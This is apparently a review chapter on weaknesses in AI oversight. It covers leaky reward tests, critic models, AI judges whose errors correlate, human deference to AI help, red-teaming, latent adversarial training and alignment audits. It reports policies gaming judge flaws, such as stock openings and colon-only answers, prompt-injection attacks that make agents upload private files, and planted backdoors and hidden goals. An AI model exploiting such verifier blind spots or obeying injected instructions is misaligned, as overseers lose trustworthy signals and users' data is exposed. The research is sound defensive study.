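The errors of a real test suite differ somewhat from both planted faults and random flips. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang compared two real suites by training a small Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. The model was rewarded either by the original tests, about three per task, or by a separate set of about 105 per task. Training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang then used the larger suite to score both versions on 292 other tasks.

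The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stronger tests. On the other tasks, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the results rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The stronger tests therefore measured performance more accurately but did not make the model much better at programming.

About 15% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded failed the larger suite, and this share hardly changed during training. The earlier example of repeated training predicts a similarly stable share for an error that always passes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one program that passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the larger suite, so all the reward went to false acceptances. Even so, the overall share of false acceptances did not grow. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed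 no growth, though only one of the two had enough data to detect a moderate increase.

The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang could therefore predict where false acceptances would occur by sampling 16 programs per task before training and running both suites on them (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

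The larger suite was imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The experiment also used small models and short tasks, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would learn to exploit weak tests on longer tasks.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

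Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by asking whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. The flips in the experiments by Lv and by Plesner did not depend on anything the model wrote, so it could not learn to cause them. A weak MBPP test lets certain wrong programs through on one task, and these may have little in common with the wrong programs that pass on other tasks. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 definitely wrong programs differed from one another. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words worked on every question, so training could reinforce the same habit thousands of times.

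Real verifiers can have faults of this kind too. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose AI judge approved certain stock openings regardless of what followed. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of one such opening. Chance also affects whether a policy finds a fault. In another experiment with an AI judge, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed.

Some errors fall between random and systematic. Zhu and Kang trained models on answer keys that contained the models' own mistakes. A model could not trigger these errors at will, but the errors followed its existing tendencies. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

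The survey's explanation fits the evidence, but it is easier to apply after training than before. A fault that no run has exploited may be impossible to exploit, or the policy may not have found it yet. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run.

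### How error rates change as the policy improves

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on a fixed set of outputs, but the outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without an answer key. It rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its false-acceptance rate was 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. Even if it had accepted every correct answer, its J would have been only 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one.

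The rate of false alarms also varied, with the verifier rejecting 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If a verifier like this provided the reward, a model that had mastered the easy problems would get much less reliable feedback on the hard ones it still had to learn.

That study compared different models rather than following one through training. Egashira and colleagues tracked their models during training and saw the false acceptance rate for near misses rise to nearly 100% within 50 steps. In Zhang's experiment, however, the share of false acceptances among rewarded programs stayed flat. A rate measured before training may therefore stay accurate or become badly out of date. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success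 alongside the reward.

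## Critique models and AI judges

A critic is a model that developers train or prompt to point out flaws in another model's output. A person can read the critique before giving a verdict, or an AI judge can give the verdict instead. How much a critic or judge adds to human review depends on which errors it recognises. Suppose a reviewer catches 10% of hidden errors. A critic that points out half of the rest raises this to 55%, provided the reviewer accepts every valid point, but a critic with the same blind spot as the reviewer leaves it at 10%. Critiques can also make a reviewer less accurate if they raise false alarms or the reviewer trusts them too much.

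### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques by imitating human labelers' critiques. The models critiqued summaries of one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game.

Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model itself, labelers found at least one flaw in 54% without critiques and 78% with them, and the average quality rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

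To check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had labelers write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half of these flaws. The writers of the summaries considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not noticeably increase the share of false alarms.

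Because the critic learned only by imitation, the researchers thought it unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. It could help a hurried labeler notice what a more careful one would have caught, but it had little chance of exposing a kind of flaw that none of them recognised.

The study also compared the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it can describe. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's estimate of the probability that each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw. For summaries, choosing by the probability estimates gave better answers than choosing by the critiques, and larger models did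 not close this gap.

The model therefore had information about quality that its critiques did not convey. It may, for instance, have associated certain writing styles with poor answers, rather than identified a specific flaw and failed to mention it. The gap appeared in a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than probability estimates on addition problems and reading comprehension. Where the gap exists, a reviewer who reads only the critique misses some of the model's information about possible problems.

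### CriticGPT

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to critique computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT received a question and an answer, quoted parts of the answer and commented on possible problems. In one case, a program was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named directory would also pass.

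Training a critic with human feedback has the same problem, because people who overlook a bug cannot tell that a critique has overlooked it too. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a code review, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could see which critiques had caught it. The researchers used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Contractors also tried their bugs on an existing critic and were asked to keep those it missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

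The researchers tested CriticGPT on held-out inserted bugs and on natural bugs that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The reviewers made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

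Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on the natural bugs. OpenAI's public summary also gives a figure of 63%, but for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. Both figures are correct, and they are almost the same by coincidence.

CriticGPT also produced more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Longer lists of problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also an imaginary one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of starting from scratch, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms would produce the best training data, because they never trained a coding model on the resulting labels.

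The most direct evidence about uncaught errors came from ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. This exposed hundreds of errors in answers that had been approved. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

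The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so some of the difference between the two percentages comes from selecting more suspicious answers. Comparing them therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the critic improved human judgement, though the selection is still useful to a developer deciding which answers to review again. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique, which the experiment couldn't detect because it had no independent ground truth.

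### What a critic learns from known errors

CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, so before the researchers added a search procedure that produced longer critiques, it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. As a result, it did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

The ranking process may have encouraged this. Suppose a contractor inserts an off-by-one error into a binary search that already contains the overflow bug. A critique that mentions both errors is better than one that mentions only the off-by-one error, but a contractor who has never heard of the overflow problem may mark it as a false alarm and rank the better critique lower. Training would then teach the critic to leave out a real bug it had found.

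Both test sets also consisted of errors that people already knew about, since contractors had inserted the bugs in one set and caught those in the other. An error that no contractor could think of or recognise would appear in neither set, so a high detection rate on these tests is little evidence of how well such errors would be detected. The inserted bugs were harder and more serious than the natural ones, but also less typical of the model's errors.

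The training did carry over to some extent. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a ChatGPT model with similar amounts of training. It also found problems in answers that did not involve code. So learning from known errors can help a critic find others that a particular annotator missed, even if it doesn't help with errors that every annotator would miss.

On difficult programming-competition problems, however, critiques from an early version of the critic gave contractors no significant help. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. One had passed the problem's test suite and the other had failed. The researchers suspect that the critiques didn't help because of a difference in computing effort, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems and the critic wrote only one critique of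 each program. If so, critics would help least where a model's answers are hardest for people to check.

### When people repeat the AI's mistakes

A critic that points out flaws gives a reviewer reasons to doubt an answer. Other forms of help suggest what the answer should be, which can make the reviewer less inclined to doubt it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements with and without such help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and judging whether a model was being deceptive. They were chosen because they had reliable answers and current models still made many mistakes on them.

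A group of 416 paid raters made 35,613 judgements, with at least three people answering each question under each of three conditions. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short explanation, but did not see the model's confidence in them. In the third condition, a Gemini model divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The most common answer among three raters counted as the committee's verdict.

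Without help, human committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but they often failed on different questions. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect method of choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time.

| | Help from Sonnet (candidate answers) | Help from Gemini (divided tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
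| Committee accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. People with help were right more often when the AI was right, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. With Sonnet's help, the share of all questions on which people corrected the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this drop, even though those corrections matter most for training an AI on mistakes it cannot detect by itself.

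The pattern also appeared in a safety task. Without help, committees recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. The rate fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% with Gemini's divided tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Offering raters alternatives did little to prevent deference. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% of the time in one about values. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its wrong answers convincing on their own. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

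Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the help, such as differences between the raters, may explain part of the change. Each kind of help also used a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model mattered more. The researchers divided questions by the AI's answers in a separate test, not by the advice each rater saw. On two datasets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. The effects also varied widely. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test of bias, while Sonnet's candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a test of facts.

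The researchers also tried collecting human and AI answers separately and then choosing between them, mostly by confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and model. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than using only the more accurate source. People and models made different mistakes, but their confidence did not show reliably enough which was right.

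Neither kind of help was a critique, so these results do not contradict the results for summaries and code. They suggest measuring how often people correct the AI, as well as how often people are right. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

### AI judges without a person

Replacing the reviewer with an AI removes the problem of deference, but an AI judge has its own blind spots. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and confirmed that each was detectable. Two older open-weight models reviewed the papers and caught 12.1% of the errors. When prompted to cross-check the papers' claims, they caught 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any claim that reversed a trend, such as a statement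 that accuracy fell with size when the tables showed it rising. When given the figures as well as the text, the models caught fewer errors and gave higher scores.

With a better prompt, the models found some of these errors, so they could recognise them but had not checked for them. Similarly, people supervising a coding agent missed defects mainly because they did not check for the relevant risk. In both cases, a more specific instruction would help more than additional reviews of the same kind.

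Some blind spots are specific to AI judges. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve an answer that contains only a colon, which hardly any human reviewer would do. Training against such a judge can teach a policy to exploit the flaw. Judges can also raise unusual false alarms, such as flagging a software feature as nonexistent when it was released after their training.

Newer judges do much better on well-defined questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked 18 models whether an output met a single written requirement. Two groups of people had independently labelled all 2,458 cases and settled their disagreements. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on requirements that the output met and on those it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7% against the human annotators'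 94.5%. GPT-5.4 did best on records of coding agents at work, with 89.4% against the annotators' 90.5%. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped, but further votes added little because the judge made the remaining errors consistently.

### Whether different models miss the same errors

If one judge makes the same mistake every time, a different model might catch it. Developers often use panels of judges for this reason, and some keep a training example only when enough judges agree. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same examples.

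In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted the errors. In the main comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, 35 of which (41.2%) both had caught. Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors, which is 21 fewer than Claude and GPT-5.4 found together.

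Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items with two GPT-5.4 reviews, those reviews together found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline comparison also used the best of three Claude runs, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. An unaudited program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors using line numbers and Korean keywords, although many of Claude's comments were in English. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 expected if the two reviewers' misses had been independent.

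Peng and colleagues found what looks like much less overlap. Among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, rejecting work that met the requirement, while the other two tended to be too lenient, accepting work that didn't. This difference keeps overlap low.

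Two other studies found that judges' errors were strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

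Kohli summarises the problem as a number of effective votes. If n judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average vote is the same as for

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

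Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so using different suppliers did not make the judges more independent. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

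### Why the overlap figures differ

These studies measure different things. Song's 41.2% is the overlap between the errors that two reviewers found. The overlap between the errors they missed was higher. Both reviewers missed 65 (57%) of the 115 errors that at least one of them missed. This second overlap matters more for corrective data, because an error that both reviewers miss goes uncorrected.

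A percentage overlap also depends on how often judges are wrong. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.64% of items, which gives an overlap of about 4%. An overlap of 16.1% is therefore about four times what chance would produce. The correlation allows for this. For judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, it is

φ = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

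The table puts the results on this scale. The figures marked "calculated" are rough conversions. Those for Peng and colleagues assume that overlap means shared errors divided by errors either judge made.

| Study | Judges | Task | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Three frontier models | Checking written requirements | About 0.2 (calculated) |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Finding planted errors | About 0.3 (calculated) |
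| Kohli | Nine models | Relations between sentences | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 |
| Shi and colleagues | Sonnet and Gemini | Safety-related questions | 0.60 |

All the studies find positive correlations between judges' errors, but the strength varies. The remaining differences are partly due to the tasks. Judges looking for a detail in a long record can make different mistakes, whereas judges choosing between two answers may share the same idea of a good answer.

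Wrong reference answers can also make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose two judges independently make real errors on 5% of items, but 3% of the reference answers are wrong. When both judges correctly disagree with a wrong reference answer, that counts as a shared error. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly affected the correlation in their main panel of open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. Bad reference answers would matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time.

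Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with the two models' errors (0.41) than the models' errors did with each other (0.60). An unassisted person therefore added more independent information than a second model, despite being no more accurate. This advantage shrinks if people see the model's answer first.

Judges can share a blind spot even when the average correlation between their errors is low. Suppose ten judges make independent errors on 20% of ordinary items, but all ten are always wrong about a special 1%. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.04, and the formula gives more than seven effective votes. Yet the panel unanimously approves the wrong answer on every special item, so all of these errors stay in the training data even if developers keep only examples with unanimous support.

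### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win, and a judge may find it easier to assess a specific objection than the whole answer.

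Early experiments with human debaters had mixed results, according to Saunders and colleagues. McAleese and colleagues cite later work in which judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. The judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. The debaters in that setting had seen evidence that the judges had not, so debate could reveal what was in the story.

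Debate may help less when nobody recognises the error. Assigning one model to oppose an answer gives it a reason to look for flaws, much as the instruction to cross-check did for AI reviewers of papers. But if both debaters lack the knowledge needed to find the flaw, the judge hears no valid objection. Because current models make correlated errors, this will probably happen more often than it would with independent debaters.

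## Red-teaming and adversarial training

Critics and judges assess only the outputs a model has produced. Some failures appear only after an unusual request, and even a perfect judge cannot flag them if nobody makes that request during training. Red-teamers search for such requests, and adversarial training uses the failures they find as corrective data.

In red-teaming and adversarial training, developers choose a behaviour to prevent, such as leaking a user's private files. A person or a model searches for inputs that produce it, an overseer judges the resulting outputs, and the developers train the model on the failures. The search then starts again on the retrained model.

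Both the search and the judge limit what this loop can correct. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, the search provokes 40 of them, and the judge recognises 70% of whatever kinds it sees. The corrective data then covers 28 kinds. A perfect search would raise this to 70, and a perfect judge would raise it to 40.

The two limits interact when developers also train the attacker, because the judge's verdict is then the attacker's reward. The attacker earns nothing for provoking a failure that the judge misses, so training steers it away from the judge's blind spots. Training also steers it toward provoking harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, since these earn a reward.

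### Who searches, and for what

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's early chatbots and collected 38,961 attacks. They instructed workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave a few example topics, but otherwise let workers choose their own. Reviewers later sorted a sample of the attacks by theme, and the most common themes were discrimination, hate speech and violence.

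The models had learned some Python, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions, but they prescribed as little as possible to encourage creativity. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, such as asking the model to play a malicious character.

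The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers wrote 80% of them, and some workers, who were paid a fixed amount per task, reused a template that asked for insulting terms beginning with a given letter, changing the letter each time.

The workers who attacked the model also judged its replies. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train the model that scored harmlessness. The researchers did not define "harmful". When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some workers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could evaluate the answers. A worker who knew no chemistry might have picked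 a reply that sounded more alarming over one that would have worked.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to detect offensive content then judged the chatbot's replies. This method uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by writing questions by hand. But the classifier would not have flagged a polite reply containing a dangerous medical error.

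Automation does not guarantee variety either. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red-teamers have often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the risks a search covers depend partly on the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. It warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

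### An injury classifier under attack

Ziegler and colleagues built a classifier to block injuries in stories, and it shows how much repeated attack and retraining can achieve on a simple task. They chose injuries to make judging easy, since people can usually recognise them without special expertise.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled passages of fan fiction, each ending with a sentence written by a language model. They then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote passages that they believed described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples, although labelers marked only 46% of them as injurious. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that still got past the classifier.

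In the third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking a word showed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. A contractor could start with a violent passage and swap words until the classifier accepted it, as long as the passage still described the injury. This round added 4,904 examples. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary passage from the training set for every adversarial one they added.

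| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but someone using the tool could still find more than two an hour. The tests also used the same kinds of attack as the training, so the measured resistance may not extend to other kinds.

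The classifier showed no improvement on ordinary passages, but it had little room to improve because the researchers had set a very strict threshold that blocked anything scoring above about 0.2%. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, but it barely affected the quality of the stories, since the generator could try again. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strictness. A developer whose model must answer a particular question correctly may not be able to discard so many answers.

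The failures that remained seemed milder. In the worst of ten passages that contractors found to fool the original classifier, a character turns out to have lost a hand. In the worst of ten that fooled the final one, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier with the same tool and different tactics, they found failures with direct, serious injuries. The contractors' examples were therefore milder partly because of how the contractors searched.

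Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. So most of these weaknesses had been there from the start, and three rounds of attacks had not removed them.

Adversarial passages were also harder to label. Pairs of labelers disagreed about 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. An attacker who must get a passage past a classifier while still describing an injury tends to write borderline cases, where people are less sure of the correct label.

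Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacks, but they had no automatic source of ground truth, so they rewarded a language model for writing passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the passage was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, so the model earned its reward without finding a missed injury. Its passages also became repetitive.

### Mistakes made with confidence

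Ziegler's contractors were looking for cases where the classifier was confident and wrong. Researchers had studied such mistakes, which they call "unknown unknowns", well before chatbots were common. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains why these mistakes escape correction. If an image classifier is unsure whether a photo shows a cat, the system asks a person to check. If the classifier is certain, nobody checks, so its confident errors go uncaught however good the human checkers are.

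*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, uses a contest to find these errors. It invites people to submit examples that a model will get wrong and pays more for worse failures. If a classifier gives a hateful web page a 1% chance of being hateful, that page earns more than one scored at 45%. Uncertain cases will reach a reviewer anyway, so the payment directs effort to errors that routine checking would miss. Somebody must still confirm that the page is hateful, and participants can submit only failures they have thought of or come across.

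*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to guide this search in any model. The method also depends on an "oracle", an outside source of correct labels, because the model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the idea to agents that learn in a simulator. In that paper, "blind spot" means a situation the agent cannot recognise, not an error the overseer misses. For example, if a driving simulator represents ambulances and cars in the same way, an agent trained there cannot learn to pull over for an ambulance.

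After training, an oracle gives feedback on the agent's actions in the real environment, and the researchers train a second model to predict where the agent will go wrong. This is difficult because two different situations can look the same to the agent. Driving on might be correct nine times and wrong the tenth, when the vehicle behind is an ambulance. The tenth label could reveal a blind spot, or the oracle could have made a mistake. The method models both the agent's inability to tell situations apart and the oracle's errors. In experiments, it predicted blind spots better than the alternatives, and the agent avoided serious mistakes while asking the oracle for help far less often.

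Corrections cover the situations that the agent reaches by itself, including those missing from demonstrations because a competent driver doesn't get into them. The paper finds that demonstrations and corrections each have their own biases and that the better choice depends on the task.

### Changing activations instead of inputs

An input affects a model's output only through the activations it produces, the numbers passed between the network's layers. Latent adversarial training changes these activations directly, so nobody has to find the input that would trigger a failure.

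Write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h stands for the earlier layers, which turn the input x into activations, and g for the later layers, which turn the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training can add a small change δ to the input (for text, to the numbers that represent each word). It looks for the change that does most harm, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that harm:

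min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x + δ)), y).

Here y is the desired output, L measures how far the actual output is from it, and ε limits the size of the change. Latent adversarial training moves the change to a deeper layer:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y).

Suppose a secret phrase makes a model produce insults. Developers who do not know the phrase may still be able to push the model into the same state by changing its activations during an ordinary request. Training the model to answer politely despite that change could then weaken its response to the phrase as well. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this method, called latent adversarial training, on image classification, language understanding and text generation. The method improved resistance to hidden triggers planted by the researchers and to kinds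 of attack absent from training. The paper also reports cases in which training for robustness made models more vulnerable to new failures.

The method reduces the need for a search, but it still needs a judge to supply the desired output, y. If an overseer has approved a binary search with the overflow bug, that program becomes y, and training teaches the model to write the bug even when its activations change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version that pushes the activations towards particular harmful behaviours. Developers must first decide which behaviours to target, so they will not target one that nobody recognises as harmful.

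The size of the perturbation, ε, also matters. If it is too small, the perturbed activations may never resemble those that cause a real failure, and if it is too large, the model may be trained to resist activations that no input could produce.

### Automated attackers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-Red project runs a large-scale version of the loop. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack, such as the agent uploading a private file. A program can often check reliably whether the attack succeeded, which makes judging much easier than it was for injuries in fiction.

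OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while people succeeded in 13%. An early version discovered a new kind of attack, which inserts text that imitates the target model's reasoning. This worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Automated search can therefore find failures that people had missed, and training on them can make those failures much rarer.

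OpenAI reports that about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct attacks now works on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker with different methods. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a red-teamer's output determines what a defender can learn, and cites evidence that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training data. Even small differences can matter, as in one case it cites where rewording a single data-extraction attempt raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

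*AutoPI* reports that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against only one defender. Once one method works reliably, finding another earns the attacker no extra reward. Training several defenders alongside the attacker removes this easy reward as the defenders adapt. In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), an attacker that trained alongside its defender found attacks 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender. The measure compared the meanings of sentences, so it may count two wordings of the same trick as different or miss a new trick.

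Automated tools also depend on people to define the scope of the search. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system with more than 45 attack strategies but acknowledges that no fixed catalogue is complete and that AI judges can share the biases of the models they assess. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) grants that automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks, finding more vulnerabilities faster and at lower cost. But it argues that these comparisons rely on the benchmark's definition of the threat and may leave out some of the people who will use the system. It compares this to medical trials that excluded women, which could be sound for the people they studied and still give no information about women.

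Failures can also arise without an attacker. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for types of ordinary question that lead a model to violate its developer's principles for how it should behave. Each type is a description in words, such as questions in Chinese about a certain subject, rather than one peculiar string of text. Anthropic's summary reports tests on seven models and 12 principles, in which innocent questions led to sexist names for courses and enthusiastic recommendations of illegal goods. This search is more likely to find failures that real users will encounter, but it tests only against principles that somebody has written down.

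### Audits for unknown behaviours

An alignment audit starts with less information than most red-teaming, because the auditor must work out what is wrong with a model as well as how to trigger it. Researchers test auditors by secretly planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditors find it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that held hundreds of conversations with each test model uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. People still had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Another agent found a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Combining the findings of many such agents raised the success rate to 42%.

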